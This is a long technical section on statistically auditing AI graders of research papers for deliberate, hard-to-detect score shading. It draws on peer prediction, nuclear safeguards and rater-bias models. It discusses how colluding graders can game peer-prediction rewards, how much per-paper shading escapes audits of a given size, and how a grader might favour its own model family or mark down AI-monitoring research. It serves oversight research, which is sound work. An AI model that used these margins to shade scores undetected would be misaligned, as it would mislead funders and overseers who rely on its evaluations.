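Because models share errors, an auditor with ten models' scores for 100 papers also has only 100 observations, not 1,000. When Hossain and colleagues compared good answers with bad ones on samples of 100 items, a test that treated every judge's vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each item once found one in only 52%.

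Other models are still useful for screening. If one grader differs from several others on a particular topic, the auditor knows which papers to send to human experts. The auditor needs the experts even when the models agree.

### Rewarding informative agreement

Peer prediction tries to get honest reports from a group when nobody can check the answers. It pays each member according to how well its answer helps to predict the others' answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted the method to language models. A separate model, which can be much weaker, acts as the predictor. It estimates how likely participant B's answer is, reads participant A's answer, and estimates again. A's reward is

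log(probability of B's answer after reading A's) − log(probability before)

If A's answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, A gains log 2 (about 0.69). If it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, A loses the same amount. A grader that gave every paper a 7 would gain nothing, even when others also gave a 7, because its scores would not help predict anyone else's.

If all participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how answers tend to go together, the method makes honesty an equilibrium, which means that nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for large, varied groups whose beliefs differ.

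These proofs assume that each participant's report depends only on its own honest answer. Graders that collude can base their reports on something else they all see. Suppose two honest graders each accept half the papers and agree on 70% of them. Each then receives a reward of log(0.7/0.5) when they agree and log(0.3/0.5) when they don't, which averages about 0.08. Now suppose both accept exactly the papers on a favoured topic, which make up half the pool. They always agree, and once the predictor's estimates reflect this, each receives log(1/0.5), or about 0.69, more than eight times the average reward for judging quality honestly. The graders don't need to communicate if they already have the same preference.

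Shading would be harder to spot if all the graders took one point off every paper on a topic and otherwise scored honestly. A predictor that knew the topic could still infer one score from another as well as before, so the shading would not reduce the graders' reward. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove a related result for a large class of these reward schemes. Honesty can never bring a strictly higher reward than certain equilibria in which participants agree to relabel what they saw and then report the new labels faithfully.

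*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) requires the language models' reports to be independent once the truth is fixed, and argues that they are because the models run separately. The evidence on correlated errors contradicts that argument. Models that run separately can still make the same mistake because they learned it from similar data.

Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four participants in which one, two or three had instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a lone deceiver earned less than the honest participants, but deceivers earned more once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller predictor, honest participants still earned more when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The researchers describe guarantees against collusion as a challenge for future work. The rewards also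 tracked accuracy far better in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) than in the humanities (0.02), which suggests the method may work poorly on fuzzy research questions.

The incentive also affects a grader only if developers train it on these rewards or it otherwise tries to earn them. An untrusted grader with another aim might accept a lower reward.

Adding some checks against the truth does not necessarily fix the method. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) considers evaluators who could save effort by all reporting the same easily obtained signal, such as one based on an item's description. In this setting, common peer-prediction schemes combined with spot checks need at least as many checks to make honesty the better choice as a scheme that relies on spot checks alone. For research scores, the nearest equivalent of a spot check is sending randomly chosen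 papers to human experts.

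## Testing for an overall bias and the number of papers it takes

To test for an overall bias, an auditor checks whether the differences between the grader's scores and the reference scores average zero over a random sample of papers.

### The basic audit

Suppose an AI grader has scored 10,000 proposals out of 10. The auditor draws 200 at random and has human experts score them. The grader's scores average 0.32 points below the experts', and the 200 differences have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5 points. The standard error of the average is

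1.5 / √200 ≈ 0.106 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from −0.53 to −0.11. It excludes zero, so the bias is significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The interval is more useful than the test result because it shows that the bias could be from about a tenth of a point to half a point.

An SD of 1.5 points is a realistic assumption for research. It combines about 1 point of error in the average of four reviewers, 0.5 points of grading noise and 1 point of honest disagreement between the grader and the reviewers (√(1² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1.5). The comparison of GPT-5 Pro with The Unjournal's experts gave a similar figure, equivalent to about 1.4 points.

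### What a single score can prove

To see how little one score reveals, compare two explanations for it: the grader is fair, or it takes 0.3 points off everything. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed score if the grader shades, divided by its probability if the grader is fair. If the differences follow a normal curve with standard deviation s, and shading lowers every score by b, then a score x points below the reference gives

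likelihood ratio = exp[(b·x − b²/2) / s²]

With b = 0.3 and s = 1.5, a score 1.5 points below the reference gives a ratio of only 1.2. Even a score 3 points below, which an expert might well question, gives about 1.5.

Ratios from separate papers multiply, so their logarithms add. If the grader does take off 0.3 points, each score adds b²/(2s²) = 0.02 to the total logarithm on average. A ratio of 20 to 1 has a natural logarithm of about 3.0, so the auditor needs about 150 scores for the expected total to reach that level. Even with 150 scores, about one in nine audits of a grader that shades would favour the conclusion that it was fair.

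### Choosing the number of papers

The test finds a bias when the average difference lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance moves the average up or down, so a true bias of exactly 1.96 standard errors would trigger the test only half the time. For 80% power, the bias has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting the bias equal to 2.80 × SD / √n and solving for the number of papers gives

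n ≈ 7.85 × (SD / bias)²

The table uses an SD of 1.5 for a reference built from four reviewers per paper. With one reviewer, whose own error is about 2 points, the SD rises to about 2.3.

| Bias to detect, in points | Papers needed with four reviewers each | Papers needed with one reviewer each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 166 |
| 0.3 | 196 | 461 |
| 0.2 | 442 | 1,038 |
| 0.1 | 1,766 | 4,153 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many papers. Using one reviewer per paper requires more papers but less work from the experts. To detect a bias of 0.3 points, the auditor needs 461 papers with one reviewer each, or 196 papers with four reviewers each, which takes 784 reviews. One reviewer per paper takes fewer reviews because extra reviewers reduce only the reviewers' error, while extra papers also average out the grader's noise and its disagreements with the reviewers.

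We can compare the formula with Sunkavalli's test, in which an old and a new version of a model scored the same essays. The differences between their scores had an SD of 47 to 104 points out of 1000, depending on the pair of versions. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, because those changes shifted scores by 45 points or more. The fifth change shifted scores by 19 points and took about 100 essays to detect, with a detection rate of 99%. For a shift of that size and an SD of 47, the formula gives 48 essays for 80% power, and the equivalent formula for 99% power gives about 110.

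A small audit that finds no significant bias is weak evidence that the grader is fair. With 50 papers and an SD of 1.5, the test would miss a bias of 0.3 points about 70% of the time. To show that a grader is close enough to fair, an auditor can choose a tolerance in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. With a tolerance of 0.3 points either side of zero, the auditor needs about 263 papers for an 80% chance that a 95% interval will pass, even if the grader has no bias.

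### How much shading can escape an audit

If a grader scores N papers and the auditor checks a random share a of them, the sample contains a × N papers. The test has 80% power to detect an average shift of 2.8 × SD / √(a × N). Multiplying by N gives the corresponding total over all the papers:

total shift = 2.8 × SD × √(N / a)

| Papers graded | Papers audited | Shift per paper caught 80% of the time | Total shift, in points |
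|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 0.30 | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 (all) | 0.04 | about 420 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 (2%) | 0.03 | about 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 (0.02%) | 0.30 | about 300,000 |

In the first case, a grader could take 0.3 points off every paper and still escape one audit in five. If the auditor keeps checking 2% of papers as the workload grows, the shift per paper that a grader could make at the same risk of detection shrinks, but the total shift across all papers grows with the square root of their number. Even checking every paper wouldn't reduce the possible shift per paper to zero, because the reference scores contain noise.

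A grader trying to avoid detection would probably not accept an 80% risk of being caught. With 200 papers, the test would detect a 0.2-point shift about 47% of the time and a 0.1-point shift only about 16% of the time.

The auditor can do better by pooling audits. Suppose a grader scores papers 0.1 points too low throughout ten audits of 200 papers each. If the auditor tests each audit separately and sets the thresholds so that the ten tests together have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one test will detect the shift about 27% of the time. A single test of all 2,000 differences will detect it about 85% of the time.

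### Small losses of nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. A plant that reprocesses spent fuel may handle tonnes of plutonium a year, and somebody could repeatedly take amounts small enough to be hidden by measurement error. The inspectors add the net inflow to the opening inventory and subtract the closing inventory. They call the result "material unaccounted for", and measurement error alone can make it differ from zero.

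Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 estimate for a large Japanese plant. Inspectors wanted to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, but if measurements had an error of 1%, they could be 95% confident that a loss was real only if it exceeded 246 kg a year. The 246 kg is 3.29 times the SD of the measurement error. This multiplier corresponds to the 2.8 in the grading audit, but is for a one-sided test with 95% power.

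This limit grows in direct proportion to the plutonium handled, because the estimate is based on a 1% error that doesn't average out. Errors in a grading audit can also fail to average out if the reviewers share a tendency to score too high or too low. If the differences have an SD of 1.5 points and a correlation of just 0.02 between any two papers, no number of papers could reliably reveal a bias smaller than about 0.6 points.

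An ordinary statistical test doesn't account for how an opponent might respond to it. Inspection games, a branch of game theory surveyed in *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), add an opponent who chooses how to cheat. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) sets out the main result for nuclear material. In its model, a plant operator wants to divert a fixed total, M, and decides in advance how to divide it among n periods. The inspector sees all the balances at the end and chooses a test with a limited false-alarm rate.

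If the measurement errors are normally distributed with known variances and correlations, the inspector's best test adds up all the balances and raises an alarm when the sum is too large. The operator's best plan is to spread the loss, taking more in periods that contribute more to the error in the total. Neither side can do better by changing strategy alone. The probability of detection is

Φ(M / S − z)

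where S is the SD of the total error and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the errors are independent and equally large, S grows with the square root of the number of periods. Over four times as many periods, the operator can therefore divert twice as much at the same risk.

For AI graders, the theorem supports testing the overall average when the concern is that a grader steadily pushes scores in one direction. The theorem doesn't cover a grader that marks down one topic and marks up others, since the total may not change. It also treats every kilogram as equally valuable, whereas a half-point change in score matters much more for a paper near the cutoff than for one far from it.

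The theorem assumes that timing doesn't matter and that the operator can't change the plan. Avenhaus and Zamir also analyse a two-period game without these assumptions. The inspector can raise an alarm after the first period, and the operator continues only if the first balance doesn't look too suspicious. They could solve this game only numerically, but it suggests that an auditor should hide interim results from the grader, which might otherwise shade less whenever its average began to look unusual.

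Their model also suggests how much power is enough to deter cheating. Suppose the operator gains 1 unit from a successful diversion and loses b units if caught. Ignoring losses from false alarms, diversion stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 1/(1 + b). That chance must exceed 20% if the penalty is four times the gain, and 80% if the penalty is a quarter of the gain. This reasoning works only if the opponent cares about getting caught, which an auditor can't assume of an AI grader.

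### Why no single test is best

The test of the total has the best worst-case chance of detecting a loss, but other tests can be much better at detecting other patterns of loss. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) compared six tests on a model reprocessing plant over 60 five-day periods. The table gives the detection probabilities for three of them at a total false-alarm rate of 5%.

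| Loss of plutonium | Best test if the inspector knew the pattern | Running total of the balances | Running-sum test on adjusted balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, in two blocks of six periods | 99.9% | 9.4% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg, spread in the way hardest to detect | 9.3% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| 500 kg, spread in the way hardest to detect | 94.5% | 90.3% | 26.4% |

Each adjusted balance is the actual balance minus the value the inspector would predict from earlier balances. This removes much of the measurement error that persists from one period to the next, so a sudden loss is easier to see. But a steady loss closely resembles a persistent error, so the adjustment hides the loss too. When a loss began in the first period, two tests that used adjusted balances did not reveal it until the loss stopped.

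Avenhaus and colleagues conclude that no test is best for every pattern. They suggest combining one test of each kind and controlling the total false-alarm rate. An auditor of AI graders could similarly run one test on the overall average and another for sudden changes in it, allowing each a 2.5% chance of a false alarm.

### Models that allow for more than one cause

Averaging scores treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, and it can't separate the different influences on a score. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2025) proposes Bayesian regression models that address both problems. In these models, each score reflects a position on a hidden continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the grades 1 to 10. The models estimate the cutpoints and how far each influence moves the hidden position. For example, suppose a human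 expert gives half the papers a 6 or lower. If the AI grader's scores are 0.4 units lower on the hidden scale, it will give about 60% of the papers a 6 or lower.

The auditor can include other influences in the statistical model, such as the length of the work or the AI model that wrote it. A harsh grader that happened to receive longer papers would then be less likely to look biased against length. The results include a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under the statistical model's assumptions.

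Dubois and colleagues also suggest choosing a zone around zero within which a difference is too small to matter. If the whole credible interval falls inside this zone, the auditor can treat the grader and the human as equivalent in practice. They mention a commonly used zone of 0.1 SDs either side of zero, but a funder might want a narrower one. If the funder accepts the top quarter of proposals, adding 0.1 SDs to a randomly chosen applicant's score raises their chance of acceptance from 25% to about 28%. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they illustrate the method without showing how biased real graders are.

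Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, help when different graders score different papers. A low average could then mean either a harsh grader or a weak batch of papers. The model expresses the log-odds of a given score, compared with the score one step lower, as

quality of the paper − severity of the grader − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of that step

The model can separate severity from quality if enough papers have scores from more than one grader. Sunkavalli used this method on the 12 essay graders and set zero severity at the level of the human scores. Measuring the graders against their own average changed only the zero point, leaving their order and the 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient the same. Without human scores, an auditor can therefore tell which grader is harsher, but not whether all of them are too harsh.

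Researchers sometimes use an AI grader to compare two groups of papers, such as those written with and without a new tool. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against running statistical tests directly on the AI scores. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement, false positives were most common when AI and human graders agreed almost perfectly. One likely reason is that a very consistent grader adds little noise, so even a slight bias towards one group can produce a significant difference.

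Arawjo's software package, evalstats, corrects the comparison with a method called prediction-powered inference. It combines AI scores for many papers with human scores for a random sample of them. In its simplest form, the method estimates the average human score for a group of papers as

AI average over all papers + average of (human score − AI score) over the sample

If an AI grader's scores average 6.2 over 10,000 papers, and human scores are 0.3 points higher on average in a sample of 200, the corrected average is 6.5. The correction is the overall bias with its sign reversed, so an auditor can calculate it from the same data as the basic audit. It corrects the average but not the scores of individual papers.

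The package also sets the weight given to the AI scores, which help more when they correlate strongly with human scores. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation should be at least 0.4, and that below 0.2 the grader is too poor to use. With the best weight and a very large number of AI scores, a squared correlation of 0.4 makes the estimate about as precise as having 1.7 times as many human scores. The essay graders' correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 have squares of 0.22 to 0.31, so their scores would help only modestly. The package requires at least 15 human scores, but with an SD of 1.5 points, a test on 15 papers would reliably detect only an overall bias of about 1.1 points or more.

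### Checking scores as they arrive

Waiting for the total can delay the discovery of a problem. Lyman describes a leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain that released solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The loss grew steadily for eight months before anyone noticed it, and the first sign came from the plant's material accounts, not its safety instruments.

Frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor tests the accumulated differences at five evenly spaced points, using the 5% level each time, an unbiased grader has about a 14% chance of failing at least once. Avenhaus and colleagues note that most tests are certain to raise a false alarm if the inspector repeats them forever.

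One of their six tests, the power-one test, avoids this. It limits the chance of a false alarm over an endless sequence of checks and is still certain to detect a constant loss eventually. For a grading audit, the auditor would divide each difference by the SD and keep a running sum. After i papers, the alarm sounds if the sum is further from zero, in either direction, than

√[(i + m) × (−2 ln α + ln(i/m + 1))]

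Here α is the total false-alarm probability, and m controls when in the sequence false alarms are most likely.

With α = 5%, m = 25 and an SD of 1.5 points, the alarm sounds after 200 papers if the average difference exceeds 0.32 points, compared with 0.21 for a single test planned at that point. The higher threshold allows the auditor to check after every paper and stop as soon as the alarm sounds. A bias of one point would typically trigger it after about 30 papers. But for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.3 points, the auditor needs nearly twice as many papers as in a single planned test.

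### Severity in an honest grader

All these tests use zero bias as the baseline for an honest grader, but an honest grader is usually somewhat harsher or more lenient than the reference. A large enough audit will therefore find an overall bias in almost any grader. Sunkavalli's criterion for a clear difference from the human scores flagged 11 of the 12 essay graders, although the study gave no reason to suspect any of them of shading.

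Collecting more papers doesn't solve this. Suppose honest graders' severities are normally distributed around zero with an SD of 0.64 points out of 10, the spread found in the essay audit. Suppose also that shading graders have the same spread but take off a further 0.3 points. If an auditor measures a grader's overall bias perfectly and it is exactly −0.3 points, the likelihood ratio in favour of shading is

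exp[0.3² / (2 × 0.64²)] ≈ 1.1

The auditor knows the size of the bias but has learned almost nothing about whether it is deliberate.

The measurement is still useful, because a venue with a fixed cutoff can subtract an overall bias whatever its cause, and this takes few papers. In the essay audit, calibrating with 10 human-scored essays gave about three-quarters of the improvement that 100 gave. But many decisions are still wrong after the correction. Judged by the human scores, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1000, one harsh model wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before calibration. After calibration with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

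An AI grader's severity can also depend on the quality of the work. In two of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, even after allowing for errors in the human scores. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A research grader with this tendency could show a different overall bias from one year to the next only because the submissions had improved.

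A change in a grader's severity is more informative than the level of severity. The auditor can have the grader rescore a fixed set of papers at intervals and compare the new scores with its earlier ones, so its usual severity cancels out. If the developer hasn't updated the model, a consistent drop needs an explanation. Tracking the grader's agreement with humans is less effective. With 20 essays, a test based on agreement detected the largest version change, a drop of 133 points, 77% of the time, and it could not show whether the scores had risen or fallen.

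Rescoring can miss shading too. The grader might recognise the papers and repeat its old scores. A grader that has shaded its scores from the beginning will show no change, much as the tests on adjusted balances missed a steady loss that began in the first period.

Even a large discrepancy may have an innocent cause that takes years to establish. By 1994, a plutonium fuel plant in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Residue had built up inside the equipment, but according to Lyman, measurements from outside were too inaccurate to rule out that at least 8 kg had been diverted. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

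## Testing for a bias that affects only some of the research

A grader that favours some papers and marks down others can pass any test of its overall average. Suppose a grader adds 0.5 points to a tenth of the papers, takes 0.5 points off another tenth and scores the rest fairly. The gains and losses cancel, so its overall bias is zero, and checking more papers would not help such a test detect the shading.

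If the grader adds 0.5 points to a tenth of the papers and marks nothing down, the average does move, but only by 0.05 points. With an SD of 1.5 points, the formula for the basic audit gives

7.85 × (1.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 7,070 papers

An auditor who knows which tenth to check needs far fewer.

| What the auditor does | Papers needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Tests the overall average | 7,070 |
| Draws papers at random and compares the favoured tenth with the rest | 785 |
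| Draws equal numbers from the favoured tenth and the rest | 284 (142 from each) |
| Draws only from the favoured tenth, already knowing the grader's severity on other papers | 71 |

The last row applies only if an earlier audit has measured the severity of the same version of the grader. Otherwise the auditor has to measure severity on a comparison group, which adds noise.

Knowing which papers the grader might favour matters even more when the favoured group is small. If the grader favoured only 1% of the papers, the overall test would need about 707,000 papers, while the comparison of equal groups would still need 284.

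### Comparing the grader with the reference in each group

The comparison works as in the invented audit of 240 papers. In the example below, the reference scores come from human reviewers.

| | Human average | AI grader's average | Grader minus humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on the topic | 5.8 | 6.0 | +0.2 |
| Other papers | 6.2 | 6.9 | +0.7 |

The grader scores both groups higher than the reviewers do, but its margin over the reviewers is 0.5 points smaller for papers on the topic than for the other papers. With 142 papers in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.18 points, so the difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

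A regression gives the same answer through an interaction term, which measures how far the effect of one thing depends on another:

score = 6.2 − 0.4 × topic + 0.7 × grader − 0.5 × (topic × grader)

Here "topic" is 1 for papers on the topic and 0 for others, and "grader" is 1 for the AI grader's scores and 0 for the reviewers'. The −0.4 means that the reviewers also scored papers on the topic lower, which may have been because those papers were weaker. The number that matters to the auditor is the interaction, −0.5. A regression can also include other features, such as length, but it has to account for both scores belonging to the same paper.

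Dubois and colleagues use an interaction term to look for graders that favour their own model family. In their simulated example, a person and two AI graders from different families score answers by a model from each family. Each AI grader seems to prefer the model from its own family, but the credible intervals partly overlap, so confirming this would take more data. Without the human scores, an auditor could see that the two AI graders disagreed about a model but not which of them was biased. Dubois and colleagues also warn that the usual statistics of agreement between graders can't separate random disagreement from systematic bias.

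### Differential rater functioning

Researchers who study human marking call conditional bias "differential rater functioning", the subject of a short note by Engelhard (2008), *Differential Rater Functioning*. The idea comes from the study of test questions. According to *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models*, a question functions differently when two people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly because of something like their education or gender. The paper contrasts this with "impact", where the groups really do differ in ability. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a grader gives one topic lower scores has to decide whether the grader is biased against that topic or the research on it is weaker.

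The many-facet Rasch models used to measure graders' severity can't make this distinction in their basic form. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models typically treat a rater's severity as constant across the people being assessed, which may be unrealistic when the rater is biased. The remedy is to add terms for the group. *autopsych*, a tool for analysing test data, does this for exam questions. Applied to graders, its approach turns severity into

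severity = grader's general severity + effect of the group on all graders + this grader's extra severity towards the group

The last part is the interaction, which is the grader's extra severity towards one group. Suppose a paper has an even chance of getting a 7 instead of a 6. If the grader is 0.3 units more severe towards the paper's group on the model's log-odds scale, the chance of the 7 falls from 50% to about 43%. *DRIVE-T* (2025), a method for choosing questions for chart-reading tests, tests such a term by dividing the term's estimate by its standard error and treating the result as approximately a t statistic. An estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 would give a statistic of 3, which chance alone would rarely produce.

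Researchers have already used these methods to study human raters. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes applied them to a German language exam, testing whether raters treated particular examinees, criteria and tasks differently and whether their severity depended on an examinee's gender. The raters differed strongly in general severity, though each was fairly consistent overall.

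### Gaps between groups in honest graders

An honest grader can also be harsher on some topics than on others. In Sunkavalli's audit of Portuguese essays, the shifts in a model's severity across the eight topics had an SD of about 16 points out of 1000, compared with 64 for the differences in overall severity between models. An unusual gap between topics is therefore better evidence of a problem than an unusual overall average.

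To see how much better, convert both figures to a scale out of 10. The gap between two topics would have an SD of about 0.22 points among honest graders. Suppose that a shading grader takes a further 0.5 points off one topic, and that the auditor measures a gap of exactly that size without error. The likelihood ratio in favour of shading is

exp[0.5² / (2 × 0.22²)] ≈ 13

compared with about 1.4 for an overall bias of 0.5 points. A habit the grader learned in training could produce the same gap, so 13 is the ratio against ordinary variation only.

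Research fields may differ more than essay topics do. When Sunkavalli compared the Portuguese essays with a set of English ones, the severity of five of the 11 models changed enough to count as differential functioning. The changes ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 SDs of the human scores. Asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores changed severity nearly as much on the same essays. An auditor can get a better baseline by running the same comparison on topics that the grader has no apparent reason to favour or disfavour. If gaps of half a point are common among those topics, a gap of that size elsewhere is weak evidence of bias.

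### Choosing groups from who would gain

Ideally, the auditor chooses the groups before seeing any scores, based on which outcomes an untrusted grader might favor. In sport, the obvious group is athletes from the judge's own country. For an AI grader, four features are good candidates for defining the groups.

The first thing to test is whether scores depend on which model wrote the work, because the model is usually on record and a grader could share an aim with its own copies or its model family. The effect may be small. Chae and colleagues found that telling a judge a proposal was its own raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10. Detecting a gap that small takes about 880 papers in each group if the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It would also be hard to call such a gap deliberate, because all ten models in that study showed some response to labels.

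A grader could also be biased against a particular research direction. For example, it could mark down proposals for monitoring AI systems while scoring other safety research fairly. The refusals that Souly and colleagues observed depended on the goal of the research, which gives some reason to test for this bias separately from bias based on authorship.

Papers on the same topic can also reach opposite conclusions, such as that a model can work safely without supervision or that it needs tighter limits. An auditor can compare the scores of papers whose conclusions would restrict AI systems with the scores of papers on the same topic whose conclusions would not. This controls for topic, though the two sets may still differ in quality.

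Closeness to the cutoff matters because a small shift in score changes the most decisions there. But a grader might raise some borderline papers and lower others, so the auditor should combine closeness with another feature, such as which model wrote the paper. The auditor also has to identify the borderline papers from reference scores, because any shading would already have moved the grader's own scores towards or away from the cutoff.

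Someone other than the grader should assign papers to groups, without seeing the scores. Assigning papers to the wrong group shrinks the measured gap. If a tenth of the papers in each of two equal groups belong in the other, a gap of 0.5 points shrinks to 0.4, and the audit needs about 1.6 times as many papers to detect it. The auditor should also hide the list of groups from the grader, which could otherwise shade scores based on a feature that isn't on the list.

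### The price of a wide search

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular bias might test every topic, institution and method. If the grader is fair and the auditor tests 100 groups at the 5% level, about five will look biased by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 99%.

The simplest protection is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each result has to be significant at 0.05%, which means it must be 3.48 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The table shows the sample size needed to detect a gap of 0.5 points between two equal groups, again with an SD of 1.5 and 80% power.

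| Comparisons tested | Standard errors required | Papers in each group | Relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 142 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 240 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 337 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 432 | 3.1 |

The stricter threshold is manageable, but the auditor may not be able to get enough papers for every group. Suppose the auditor can afford reference scores for 1,000 papers and divides them into 100 topics of 10 papers each. Comparing each topic with all the others would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 2 points, which are too large to call subtle.

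Leysen and colleagues used Holm's method, which protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni's does but misses fewer real effects. It holds the smallest p-value to the full Bonferroni threshold, loosens the threshold slightly for each next smallest, and stops at the first one that fails. They applied it across 12 combinations of reviewer and setting to test the effect of the research-agent statement. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average drop of 0.14 points when it gave only a rating was not significant under this method. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average drop of 0.13 points after a written review was, probably because its ratings changed more consistently from paper to paper.

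If groups overlap, a permutation test often works better. The auditor keeps the differences between the grader's scores and the reference scores fixed, shuffles which papers have which features, recalculates the gap for every group and records the largest. Thousands of shuffles show how large the largest gap tends to be when no feature matters, and the auditor can set the threshold at the value that only 5% of those largest gaps exceed.

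Sunkavalli used a similar method to test whether correcting for severity would change the ranking of 12 graders by their agreement with humans. Of the 66 pairs of graders, 16 appeared to swap places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, below the threshold of 0.107. Reporting the 16 swaps without applying that threshold would therefore have presented noise as a finding. Sunkavalli adds that the test could have missed real reversals smaller than about 0.11.

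### Testing a suspicion on new papers

An auditor can still explore the data for groups that nobody thought of, as long as the groups are then tested on papers not used in the search. For example, the auditor can split the audited papers at random, search freely in one half and choose a few groups to test in the other. With three groups, running each test at the 1.7% significance level keeps the total chance of a false alarm at about 5%.

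The largest gaps in the first half will look too large. Suppose a fair grader scores 100 groups of 40 papers each. The average difference in each group has a standard error of about 0.24 points, and the most extreme of the 100 will typically be about 0.65 points above or below the grader's overall average. In the second half, the same group's expected gap is zero.

Splitting the sample leaves fewer papers for the test. If the grader is in continuous use, the auditor can instead write down the suspected groups and test them on next month's papers, provided the developer hasn't updated the model. The second set loses its value if the auditor keeps testing new ideas on it, because it then becomes part of the search.

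### A feature nobody thinks to test

All these tests may miss a bias tied to a feature that nobody thinks to check. A grader could favour only papers with one particular combination of features, and the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

Looking for unexplained scatter instead would require a very large sample. In the example at the start of this section, where a tenth of the papers gain 0.5 points and another tenth lose 0.5, the shading raises the SD of the differences only from 1.50 to about 1.52. Even an auditor who knew the exact SD under honest grading would need about 32,000 papers to detect that increase reliably.

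An audit that guesses the wrong feature can still detect the bias if that feature overlaps with the real one. Suppose a grader adds 0.5 points to papers with a hidden feature, and 30% of the papers on one topic have it, compared with 10% elsewhere. Papers on that topic will then score an average of 0.1 points too high relative to the rest. This is a fifth of the 0.5-point effect, so detecting it takes 25 times as many papers.

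### Favouritism that mostly disappeared

A large and highly significant gap can have nothing to do with the feature that defines the group. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, asked whether reviewers who used AI were especially lenient toward papers written with AI help. They collected more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text an AI model had written, and classed a text as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%.

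These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both kinds of paper, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. A regression that controlled for research area put this difference at 0.376 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.53. From these results alone, an auditor could have reported clear favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

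Sharma and colleagues then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and one human review. AI-assisted reviews rated AI-assisted papers 0.340 points higher than human reviews did, and human-written papers 0.244 points higher. The gap between these two differences shrank by three-quarters, to 0.096 points (p = 0.058 in a one-sided test).

Comparing reviews of the same paper cancels out anything that raises or lowers all its ratings, but not a tendency to be lenient towards weak papers in general. To test for that tendency, the researchers set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and used its rating to sort the papers by quality. Where that rating was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews did. For higher-rated papers, the difference was close to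 zero. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

A rough calculation supports their explanation. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers they sorted were in the weakest group, compared with 28% of the human-written ones. If AI-assisted reviews add 0.4 to 0.5 points to weak papers and nothing to the rest, AI-assisted papers will appear to gain 0.10 to 0.12 points more than human-written ones on average. This is enough to explain the remaining 0.096 without any favouritism.

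Some of the evidence points the other way. When Sharma and colleagues ran their regression separately at each level of quality, they still found about 0.5 points of extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality. They attribute this to other differences between the papers, because the effect disappeared when they compared reviews of the same paper. For the two middle groups, those comparisons gave gaps of +0.08 and −0.09 points, which is almost exactly zero when combined. But the comparisons included only 131 AI-assisted papers, so if the differences within a paper have an SD of about 1.5 points, they could have missed a real preference of up to a quarter of a point.

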